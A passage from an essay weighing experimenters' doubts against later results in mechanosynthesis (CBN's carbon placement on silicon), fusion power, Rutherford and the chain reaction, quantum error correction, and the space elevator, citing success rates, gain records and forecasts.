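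The transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and placing a second carbon pair next to an existing one worked in 71 of 73 (97%). The experimenters then brought a loaded tool up to a pair already on the chip and joined carbon to carbon, making a chain of four atoms. This worked in 45 of 49 attempts (92%), and lengthening the neighbouring pair in the same way worked in 27 of 32 (84%). Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the whole sequence without a mistake. The last rate may be lower because the new carbon can bond to the neighbouring chain, but with only 32 attempts the drop could also be partly chance. The team's largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

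### Which bond breaks?

CBN's results on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen, show that Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was a real difficulty. When the chip withdraws, the carbon pair is bonded to the tool's germanium on one side and to silicon on the other, and where it ends up depends on which bond breaks. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) calculated that breaking the germanium bond takes 5.213 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms) and breaking the silicon bond takes 5.184. Taken literally, this difference of about half of one per cent means that the carbon should stay on the tool.

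A third possibility was that the carbon would stay bonded to the silicon atom and pull it out of the surface. Each bond between that atom and its neighbours takes only 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts to break. Together, the three bonds are stronger than the bond to the carbon, but they can break one at a time.

The tool delivered its carbon to bare silicon in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%, and in many of the others it tore out a silicon atom. At that rate, five deliveries in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. The team found it could aim for a particular arrangement for only about five steps.

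Placing carbon became far more predictable with a different surface, and removing silicon did with a different tool. The same tool that placed carbon successfully in 54% of attempts on bare silicon succeeded in 93% at a prepared site on hydrogen-covered silicon, where at most one of 351 attempts seems to have pulled out a silicon atom. To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of the bond inside the tool to 5.488 electronvolts. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

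Blue and colleagues attribute this "perfect selectivity" to replacing a single atom. The stronger bond makes that plausible, but they also changed the legs and did not report testing the two changes separately. By the statistical method they use elsewhere in the paper, a hundred successes in a hundred attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 96%.

So stickiness differs from one reaction to the next and chemists can alter it, which means it is not the fundamental barrier Smalley described. But the theorists' methods did not do especially well here either. Calculation ranked two bonds of nearly equal strength in the wrong order, and the experimenters learned which one breaks through hundreds of trials, the kind of evidence the National Research Council had asked for.

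Jones's worry about surfaces was also justified, at least for bare silicon. The gap left by one missing silicon atom kept switching between shapes even at 4 kelvin. When the team removed two atoms from adjacent rows, the atoms around the gaps rearranged into a new pair. Anyone who wants to make a part by removing silicon atoms will have to predict or prevent such changes.

### How errors add up

A success rate of 93% would please most chemists, but it is far too low for building a machine. If each step succeeds with probability p, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all n steps succeed is p multiplied by itself n times:

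P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, ten steps in a row succeed about 48% of the time. A hundred steps, which would place 200 carbon atoms, succeed about 0.07% of the time, or once in 1,400 attempts. To have an even chance of building Drexler's million-atom arm without a mistake, a process that places two atoms per step could fail on only about one step in 700,000. CBN fails on about one in 14, so it would have to fail some 50,000 times less often.

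Correcting mistakes would change these figures a great deal. If the experimenters noticed and repaired nine failures out of ten, the remaining error would be 0.7% per step, and a hundred steps would succeed about half the time. They can already notice failures, because they take a picture after every transfer. Repair is at an early stage. When a removal left a stray silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues took it away with another tool, but carbon that bonds in the wrong place would need a different repair. A machine that stops to take a picture after every step also cannot run at the million steps a second that Drexler calculated.

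### Scoring the two sides

Freitas and Merkle had listed the experiments they thought would prove the principle, so the results can be judged by the advocates' own standard. They wanted purely mechanical reactions, preferably on diamond.

| Benchmark | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Done on silicon, in 27 of 28 attempts |
| Add a hydrogen atom | Done on silicon in 2017 |
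| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Done on silicon, in 184 of 197 attempts |
| Carry out two or more reactions at one site | Done on silicon, with chains of four carbon atoms |
| Build a new diamond-like structure on diamond, repeatably | Not in the CBN papers, though the four-carbon chains on silicon are new |
| Build a sizeable three-dimensional diamond-like structure | Not in the CBN papers |
| Build a curved shell with strained bonds | Not in the CBN papers |

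Drexler was right that a tool can carry reactive atoms to a chosen place, form a chosen bond there and let go, which Smalley had claimed was impossible. Smalley's later argument about water also fails as a general rule, because these reactions took place in a vacuum. But his last objection, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, is still unresolved. CBN's list has a handful of reactions, all on silicon and all involving hydrogen, silicon or pairs of carbon atoms.

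None of this amounts to an assembler. CBN placed carbon only at 4 kelvin and in ultra-high vacuum. Moriarty had asked how anyone would recharge a used tool, and it avoids the question by supplying many tools and using each one once, whereas an assembler would have to recharge its own. The tool molecules come from ordinary chemical synthesis, and the microscope that moves them is a full-sized laboratory instrument, so the experiments have not yet produced any part of the equipment they require.

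The results also come from a single company, CBN, which has a commercial interest in them and has filed patents on parts of the work. Blue and colleagues treat the data as company property, although they will consider requests from academics. Even the sympathetic commentary in Biostasis lists independent replication among the open questions. The detailed counts of failures make the results more credible, but replication by another laboratory using the same molecules would be a much better check.

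Moriarty and Jones have proved more accurate than Smalley, mainly because they claimed less. Neither said that placing atoms was impossible. Moriarty said in 2005 that the basic steps were far beyond what laboratories could do, and laboratories took another twenty years to achieve the first of them. Advocates were right to expect that another approach might work if one failed, because CBN succeeded after giving up both the diamond surface and the pyramid-shaped handle. Jones was right that such substitutions have drawbacks, since success with carbon on cold silicon is little evidence about whether anyone can build the diamond machinery in *Nanosystems*. Moriarty's forecast of small three-dimensional objects by about 2044 is still open. Twelve years into the forecast period, CBN had made flat patterns and chains of four carbon atoms.

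## Whom does the record of fusion power support?

In the dispute over assemblers, experimenters were more cautious than theorists. The split over fusion power is less clear. Physicists who ran fusion experiments often promised power stations within a generation, while much of the doubt came from engineers who asked what such a station would have to withstand. Nobody disputes that known physical laws allow fusion, since it powers the sun. The argument is about whether and when anyone can build a plant that sells electricity.

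Plasma physicists and engineers both have some claim to be the experimenters. The physicists have spent their careers heating and confining fusion fuel. Nobody has run or maintained a fusion power plant, but engineers who study reactor walls and fuel systems come closest to having that experience. A plasma physicist's confidence is therefore good evidence about the fuel but much weaker evidence about the machinery around it.

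### The Lawson criteria

The easiest fusion reaction to produce joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hot enough to become a plasma, a gas of charged particles. When two nuclei join, they form a helium nucleus and release a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy, and because it has an electric charge, a magnetic field can keep it in the plasma, where it heats the remaining fuel. The neutron has no charge, so it escapes and carries the other four-fifths into the wall.

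In 1955 John Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, calculated the conditions a plasma must meet to be useful. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, beginning with a minimum temperature. A hot plasma loses energy as radiation and is heated by the helium that fusion produces. Both the loss and the heating grow with the square of the density, so changing the density doesn't affect which is larger. Below about 50 million degrees, the plasma radiates more energy than the helium supplies.

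Heat also leaks out. Suppose each cubic metre contains n fuel nuclei, half of each kind, at a temperature T (expressed as an energy). The confinement time τ is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks away. Let R stand for how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E for the energy of each helium nucleus. Helium then heats each cubic metre at a rate of n²RE/4. The plasma holds 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. Leaving radiation aside, the plasma keeps itself hot if the heating at least matches the loss, which means:

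n × τ ≥ 12T / (R × E)

Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time:

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² / (R × E)

Between roughly 100 and 200 million degrees, R grows about as fast as T², so the right-hand side hardly changes and physicists can aim for a single number.

Fusion experiments can reach the same triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) in very different ways. A tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma, confines a thin plasma for up to about a second. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires 192 lasers at a tiny target and makes a far denser plasma that lasts about a ten-billionth of a second. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) warns that temperature is less flexible. The MagLIF experiment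 achieved a triple product that would mean break-even at about 230 million degrees, but its fuel was at only 30 million. Quoting the triple product alone would have made MagLIF look far closer to success than it was.

### Records of energy gain

Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, so a gain of 1 is break-even. Tokamaks approached break-even quickly. Their best triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) rose about 40,000-fold between a Soviet result in 1969 and an American one in 1995. The Joint European Torus (JET), in England, reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997, which is still the tokamak record. JET's gain in 2023 was lower, at 0.37, because the team was testing longer pulses and wasn't trying to break the gain record. That run released 69 megajoules, more fusion energy than any earlier experiment.

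| Experiment | Delivered to the fuel or target | Fusion output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, 1997 | 26 megawatts | 16 megawatts | 0.63 |
| NIF, August 2021 | 1.9 megajoules | 1.3 megajoules | 0.69 |
| NIF, December 2022 | 2.05 megajoules | 3.15 megajoules | 1.5 |
| JET, October 2023 | 35 megawatts | 13 megawatts | 0.37 |
| NIF, April 2025 | 2.1 megajoules | 8.6 megajoules | 4.13 |

In March 2026, Livermore still gave its record as 8.6 megajoules, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026). NIF's director, Brunton (2026), explains in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the laboratory has since cut the lasers' maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules because debris had damaged the optics and money for refurbishment had come late. An upgrade that should yield more than 30 megajoules is due in 2032 if the government pays for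 it.

These gains leave out the electricity that runs the machine. The 2022 shot released 3.15 megajoules, but the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Popular Science's *How a US lab created energy with fusion—again* gives 300. Either figure gives a wall-plug gain of about 0.01. NIF's designers built it for nuclear weapons research and had little reason to make it efficient, so a laser built for a power plant should be more efficient. Both the laser and the target would still have to improve a great deal. Wurzel and Hsu's 2021 review estimates that practical power needs a gain of about 20 from magnetic machines and 100 from lasers.

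John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who proposed laser fusion in the 1960s, predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The NIF experiment that finally passed break-even used two million. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, told this story at an event published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), and explained that Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation. Nuckolls was right that laser fusion could work, but he underestimated the energy needed by a factor of 2,000, and few exploratory engineers would have allowed a safety margin that large.

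Experiments also produced improvements that theorists had not predicted. In 1982 physicists found that a tokamak plasma, given enough heating, suddenly holds its heat much better. They used this state, called H-mode, for more than forty years without a reliable way to calculate how much heating it needed. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss group has finally produced one. The plasma physicists therefore had some reason for their optimism, because they had seen their machines improve enormously, sometimes for reasons nobody understood.

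### Always 30 years away

People in the field have joked for decades that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke by collecting 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 and fitting curves to the number of years each one gave. They concluded that the joke was wrong and that progress was accelerating. Their figures for a first plant feeding the grid look less encouraging as dates:

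| Seen from | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | about 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | about 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | about 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | about 2041 |

The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by about 10 in the second, then held steady. This is an improvement, though any project on schedule would have a steady date.

Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, in which the wait for a demonstration plant shrinks by 2.5 years per decade and the wait for a commercial one by 4.3. (One sentence of their text swaps these slopes, but the next sentence and their table agree with this version.) If the expected date stayed fixed, the wait would shrink by ten years per decade, so a fall of 2.5 years means that the expected date for a demonstration plant moves 7.5 years later each decade, though they present the shrinking as progress. Neither slope is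 statistically significant. If there were no real trend, chance would produce slopes this steep about one time in five for the demonstration plant and one in six for the commercial one. The curved fits are statistically significant.

The sample is a bigger problem. About a dozen of the 45 statements are versions of the joke. A 2011 book that set out "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" went into the data as a forecast of 50 years. Most of the jokes concern commercial plants and so don't affect the dates in the table. But the implied date of 2012 has almost no support, because only one statement about a demonstration plant is older than 2000. It is a remark from 1989 that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away", and its past tense suggests that it was repeating an older hope. Many more statements support the slip from 2031 to 2041.

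The sample also mixes physicists with journalists and economists, so it can't show whether experimenters forecast better or worse than anyone else, but some individual forecasts are more informative. Garry McCracken and Peter Stott, who had both worked on fusion experiments, wrote in 2005 that a plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years, and the 2012 edition of their book still gave 30 years. This looks like the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. In 1989, by contrast, a committee on the safety and economics of magnetic fusion expected large-scale commercial use no earlier than 2015 and probably in 2030 or later. That forecast has held up so far. The committee's chairman, John Holdren, later became President Obama's science adviser and is now among the best-known doubters.

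### The engineers' objections

Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer who helped to run MIT's fusion centre, argued in a 1983 magazine article, "The Trouble with Fusion", that power companies would not want a fusion reactor even if physicists got deuterium and tritium to burn. All the energy has to pass through the wall around the plasma, and each square metre of wall can take only so much. A fusion reactor would therefore have to be much larger than a fission reactor of the same output, and it would probably cost more and be harder to repair.

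Holdren makes a similar case in *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024; updated 2026). He trained as a plasma theorist, so he is not a reactor engineer either, but he worked for years on studies of what reactors would cost and how safe they would be.

His first concern is the reactor wall, because the neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion quickly weaken most structural materials and make steel and most other metals intensely radioactive. The operator may have to replace parts so often that the plant can't pay for itself. JET's best run lasted about six seconds, which is far too short to show how often that would be.

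The fuel is another difficulty. Tritium is almost absent from nature, so a plant has to make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium in a "blanket" around the plasma. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make one new tritium nucleus if it hits the lithium. Some neutrons will miss, and some tritium will decay or escape, so the blanket also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power all year would burn a large amount of tritium, about 56 kilograms. According to TechSpot, people have so far made tritium this way only in laboratory conditions. Tritium is also radioactive and as hard to contain as ordinary hydrogen, and Holdren thinks keeping releases within present limits would be extremely difficult.

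Wall damage and radioactivity make repairs slow. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor of engineering at UCLA, has warned that one failure inside the plasma chamber could shut down the plant for months. One three-month repair a year would cut the plant's output by a quarter, while its owners kept paying for the building.

That matters because most of the cost of fusion electricity would come from the plant. Fusion fuel would be cheap, but so is fission fuel, and the cost of fission comes mainly from building and maintaining the reactor. Every study of fusion economics that Holdren took part in found that undercutting fission would be very hard. Some of fusion's supporters now treat cost as a separate test. MIT News' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* describes "Economic Q", a measure by Dennis Whyte of MIT and others that must exceed 1 for a plant to make a net economic gain.

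Laser fusion has further to go. Holdren writes that NIF fires two shots on a good day, while a power plant would need about ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many. Each fuel pellet cost around $10,000 when he last checked, and would have to cost a few cents for a power plant.

Some of his numbers deserve less weight than others. He admits that he has not followed fusion closely since January 2017, so the price of pellets may be out of date. He also calculates that JET fell short of true break-even by a factor of about 70, because it drew some 500 megawatts of electricity. Much of that power went into copper magnets, and a plant would use superconducting ones, which need far less. His objections about walls, tritium and repair don't depend on these figures. No experiment has yet shown that those problems can be solved or that they are fatal.

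### Was it only a lack of money?

Fusion's defenders reply that the early dates assumed money that governments never provided. The American programme plan of 1976 largely supports them. It set out five possible budgets. A demonstration plant would be running in 1990 with the largest, and in 1993, 1998 or 2005 with the next three. The smallest kept spending roughly level, and the planners thought that practical fusion might never arrive under it. Congress later let spending fall below even that level. The 1990 date depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so it is unfair to count the missing plant as the planners' mistake.

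The history of tokamaks also fits this reply. The triple product rose only while countries were building bigger machines. No tokamak has exceeded the gain JET reached in 1997, and nobody has since finished a larger one that burns tritium.

But a lack of money doesn't explain everything. Nuckolls was wrong about the physics of compressing fuel, and a larger budget would only have shown this sooner. Forecasters in 2003 knew how little governments were spending, yet the expected date still slipped by ten years over the following decade. Nobody tested the plan's dates either, and they assumed that each machine would work well enough to justify the next. The funding argument is weakest against Lidsky, who doubted that anyone would want the finished reactor. A demonstration plant in 1990 might have proved him right at great expense, though a well-funded programme might also have proved him wrong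 by spending some of the money on better walls and blankets.

Private investors are now supplying much more of the money. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to TechSpot. If funding was the main obstacle, the dates these companies have announced should prove more accurate than the old ones did.

### The position in late 2026

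The largest of them is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of MIT in 2018. It has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital the industry has attracted, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). It is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, which it expects to produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power at a gain above 10. In August 2026 CFS's chief executive described SPARC as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Later that month the company expected to start operating it "in coming months".

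SPARC depends on new superconducting magnets. A stronger magnetic field can hold plasma at a higher pressure, which allows a smaller machine. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland 2026), the company's own account, quotes its chief science officer as saying that plasma experts who reviewed the early design doubted only whether anyone could build the magnets. CFS tested a large prototype in 2021 and a second type of magnet in 2024, and has since tested 13 production magnets that behave almost identically. The doubt was about one component, and CFS answered it by building that component. SPARC could also break even in either of two ways, with the magnets at full strength or with a weaker field and the plasma in H-mode. A gain above 1 therefore looks likely, though SPARC is already behind schedule. Wurzel and Hsu moved its projected results to 2027, and those of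 ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, to 2039.

The companies have set much more ambitious dates for selling electricity. CFS plans to connect a 400-megawatt plant called ARC to the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion Energy says it will supply Microsoft by 2028. Banks (2026) reports in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s. These firms need investors, who want to know when to expect revenue.

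Senior scientists at public laboratories are hopeful about the plasma physics but more cautious about commercial plants. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times he was "confident" that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds, too short to sell. TechSpot's summary of both interviews gives no commercial date from Bécoulet. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, so his estimate and Cowley's now differ by only a few years.

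The evidence so far supports both the plasma physicists, who said they could raise the gain, and the people who studied whole reactors, who said this would not soon lead to a power plant. SPARC will test the plasma physicists' claim again. It will run in short pulses and will not breed its own tritium, so even a gain of 10 would not resolve most of the objections raised by the people who studied whole reactors.

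## When were experimenters' doubts overturned, and when did they hold?

The arguments over assemblers and fusion power are still going on, so it isn't yet known whether the experimenters' doubts were right. The argument over atomic power is settled, and it is the example people most often cite against experts who say something can't be done.

### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, ran the Cambridge laboratory where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built an accelerator and split atoms by firing protons at them. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from this was "talking moonshine". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he argued that accelerating the protons took much more energy than the broken nuclei gave back. A proton that hit its target released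 far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares the method to making antimatter at the CERN particle laboratory to run an engine.

Press reports differ on how much Rutherford ruled out. Today in Science History reproduces the wording from The Times, in which he spoke of "these atoms", which may mean only the ones his laboratory had split. In Nature's report, which Backreaction quotes, the warning covers atomic transmutations in general. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) told New Zealanders that experiments had disproved the whole hope of atomic power. Rutherford was right on the narrow reading, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that his remark holds for any single reaction. On the broad reading, he had generalised from one method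 and a few elements to every possible nuclear reaction, which his experiments couldn't support.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Berlin for London, read about the speech and looked for an exception. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so they can enter a nucleus without an accelerator. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could set off two more nuclei, and the reaction would grow by itself.

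Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain it. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog analyzes his proposals. In his main example, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and emits a pair. This would have released about a hundredth as much energy as splitting a uranium nucleus, but the number of neutrons would never have grown. It also required the bound pair, a particle nobody had observed. In another example, beryllium turns one free neutron into two, which would let the reaction grow, but each step uses up energy instead of releasing it. A colleague recalls in Web of Stories that physicists did not yet know atomic weights very accurately, and that Szilard thought beryllium's last neutron was unbound when it was in fact lightly bound. Szilard tried the experiment and it failed.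 An early draft of the patent had mentioned uranium and thorium, but he removed that passage.

The blog concludes that a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the patent. One commenter objects that the idea was hardly eccentric, since Rutherford had suggested paired neutrons in 1920. That is a fair defence of Szilard's physics, but his argument had not yet reached level one, because nobody knew whether any element had a nucleus that behaved as he needed.

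In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, so the reaction that overturned the broad version of Rutherford's doubt was happening in a laboratory within about a year of his speech.

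Experimenters still had doubts after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that he thought it a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote. Fermi's doubt was much more useful than Rutherford's, because it came with a probability and depended on something laboratories could measure, the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Within months, laboratories found that the average was more than two, and Fermi had a reactor running in 1942.

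### Can a quantum computer outrun its own errors?

A laboratory discovery overturned the broad version of Rutherford's doubt. The experimental physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond criticized quantum computing in 1996, and by the end of that year theorists had proved a theorem that answered part of their objection.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, is a physical system with two states, such as a single atom, that can be in a combination of both. A set of qubits can be in a combination of all its possible values at once, and for a few problems this allows a much shorter calculation. In 1994 Peter Shor found such a method for factoring large numbers, which would break widely used codes. These calculations are difficult to carry out because the slightest contact with the surroundings destroys the combination, a process physicists call decoherence.

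In Lu's *Light touch in quantum*, Haroche describes how he and Raimond sent atoms one at a time through a box with superconducting mirrors, where each atom met a single particle of microwave light. In 1996 they used this equipment to watch decoherence, the breakdown of delicate combinations of quantum states. That March, Haroche told Physics Today that he considered a large-scale quantum computer "an impossibility".

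In *Quantum Computing*, an article published that August, Haroche and Raimond supported this with a simple estimate. They divided the time a qubit keeps its state by the time one operation takes. The ratio, R, is roughly the number of operations a qubit survives. For a calculation to finish without an error, R has to be about as large as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of operations. Factoring even a four-bit number takes about 20 qubits and 20,000 operations, so R must be about 400,000. A useful 400-bit number is a hundred times longer, and R grows at least as the cube of the length, so it must be at least a million times larger, or 400 billion. With the best gate of the day, each qubit would have had to keep its state for a year.

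Faster gates would not help much, because the laser that drives an operation also disturbs the atom, and disturbs it more at higher power. For a large class of optical gates, they put the upper limit on R at about 3 million. Without error correction, such a machine could handle at most that four-bit number.

Theorists had already proposed correcting the errors. Haroche and Raimond replied that no detector catches every error and that every extra operation adds more. They thought error correction would become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates unless somebody discovered new physics.

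Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, who had built the gate in question, disagreed with Haroche and Raimond in letters that Physics Today printed as *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*. Their apparatus had an R of only about 10, but they had built it with just enough effort to show the effect. They also relayed word from Shor that if R reached some threshold, perhaps between ten thousand and a hundred million, error correction might work for a calculation of any length. They called the obstacles "technical, not fundamental". Haroche and Raimond replied that this was where they disagreed, and that time would settle the question, though it might take a decade. Both sides were doing first-rate experimental work, and Haroche and Wineland shared a Nobel Prize in 2012.

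### The threshold theorem

Error correction spreads the state of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Measuring these data qubits directly would destroy that state, so the machine measures helper qubits, whose results show only whether neighbouring data qubits still agree. An ordinary computer then uses the pattern of disagreements to work out which errors most likely occurred.

The extra qubits bring extra errors, as Haroche and Raimond said. The threshold theorem, which several theorists proved in 1996, shows when the correction wins. Let p be the chance that a physical component fails and p_th the threshold. The distance d measures how much redundancy the code has: a code of distance d can always repair (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors together to defeat it. The logical error rate p_L then follows, approximately:

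p_L ∝ (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Each time the code distance grows by two, the logical error rate is divided by p_th/p, which physicists write as Λ. If the physical error rate p is a tenth of the threshold p_th, raising the distance from 3 to 5 cuts the logical error rate tenfold, and going from 5 to 7 cuts it tenfold again. If p is above the threshold, increasing the distance raises the logical error rate.

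The theorem answered the objection about imperfect detectors, since it allows every component to fail, including the ones that check for errors. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) dates the result to late 1996 and adds that it holds only if the noise is neither too strong nor too strongly correlated. Whether anyone could build components that good was an experimental question, and it was reasonable for Haroche and Raimond to doubt it.

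Theorists then made experimenters' work easier by developing a code that tolerates more errors. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) reports that for many earlier codes, when each qubit could interact only with its neighbours, the threshold was one failure in 100,000 or lower. For the surface code, which lays the qubits out on a grid, the threshold was about 0.75%, hundreds of times higher.

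In 2010, fourteen years after Haroche and Raimond's article, a physicist judged them "essentially correct" in the Condensed Concepts blog post *The future of quantum computing back then*.

The first clear result against these doubts came in August 2024. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) used 101 superconducting qubits to store one logical qubit at distance 7. Its error rate was 0.143% per correction cycle, and each enlargement of the code reduced the error rate by a factor (Λ) of 2.14. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

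In October 2026 the company Quantinuum did much better with trapped ions, the kind of hardware that Monroe and Wineland had used. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, ran each code for 20 cycles at a time and counted how often the stored state came out wrong:

| Distance | Qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
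| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 in a million |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 in a million |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 in a million |

The fitted value of Λ is about 12. The last row is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 in a million, but the direction is clear.

The physical qubits still make too many errors to work without correction. Preskill (2025) lists the two-qubit gates of this machine, Helios, as 99.92% accurate, which means about 16 errors in the 20,000 operations that Haroche and Raimond allowed for a four-bit number. Their estimate for an uncorrected machine has held up for thirty years. They were wrong about error correction, with which no one had any laboratory experience in August 1996.

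### How far quantum computers still have to go

In *Scalable logical qubits*, Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) estimate that useful applications start at about 100 logical qubits with error rates near one in ten billion. The formula gives a rough estimate of the physical qubits required. At Google's rate of improvement, one such logical qubit needs a distance of 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits. At Quantinuum's rate, it needs a distance of 17 and about 430 physical qubits, so a hundred would take about 43,000, compared with the 98 in Quantinuum's Helios machine. The most demanding uses, such as breaking codes, would need more than 1,000 logical qubits with error rates a hundred thousand times lower.

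Memory is also the easiest task for a logical qubit. Lavasani and colleagues did run operations on pairs of logical qubits, which improved about ninefold between distances 3 and 5. But the operations came from a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently, and Helios is too small to repeat the test at distance 7. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on logical circuits beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods. Such claims don't always last. A month earlier, Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) had reported that better conventional algorithms had weakened another one. The same article reported a promise of useful error-corrected computing by 2028.

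The most serious remaining doubt, about correlated noise, comes from the mathematician Gil Kalai. QuEra's *Quantum Skepticism, Noise, and the Limits of Scalable Quantum Computing* (2026) summarises his conjecture that entangled qubits suffer errors together, which would break the theorem's condition. Google's team did find similar errors. About once an hour, a burst of errors struck about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, for reasons the team could not explain, and this kept the error rate of a simpler test code from falling below about one in ten billion. Correlated errors can sometimes be fixed, since a hardware change largely eliminated a different kind of burst that had struck an earlier processor every ten seconds. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that, after the recent experiments, the inner voice asking whether Kalai might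 be right "can barely be heard".

Haroche and Raimond were therefore wrong to call the obstacle fundamental, though no existing machine comes close to factoring their 400-bit number. Haroche still thinks it is "dangerous to oversell" the field, as he told Castro Bugarin in *Serge Haroche*.

### A cable into space

Experimenters' doubts about the space elevator have held so far. Vehicles would climb into space without rockets, on a cable hung from beyond geostationary orbit. That orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above one spot. Gravity would pull the lower part of the cable down, and the Earth's rotation would fling the upper part outwards. The cable would have to support its own weight, and the tension would be greatest at geostationary height.

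Nicola Pugno, a structural engineer in Turin, set out the figures in 2006. A cable of constant thickness, as light as carbon nanotubes, would need a strength of 63 gigapascals. Steel manages about 5, and because it is much heavier it would need 383. As Pugno, in *On the Strength of the Carbon Nanotube-Based Space Elevator Cable*, explains, a designer can use a weaker material by making the cable thicker towards the middle. For the density of nanotubes, the ratio between the thickest and thinnest cross-sections works out at roughly:

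taper ratio = e^(63/σ)

where σ is the strength in gigapascals. With steel the ratio is about 1 followed by 33 zeros, and with Kevlar 260 million. No known law forbids a steel elevator, but nobody could ever build one. A perfect nanotube should bear about 100 gigapascals, for which the ratio is only 1.9. On this basis Bradley Edwards, who drew up the best-known design, thought an elevator possible within 15 years for $10 billion.

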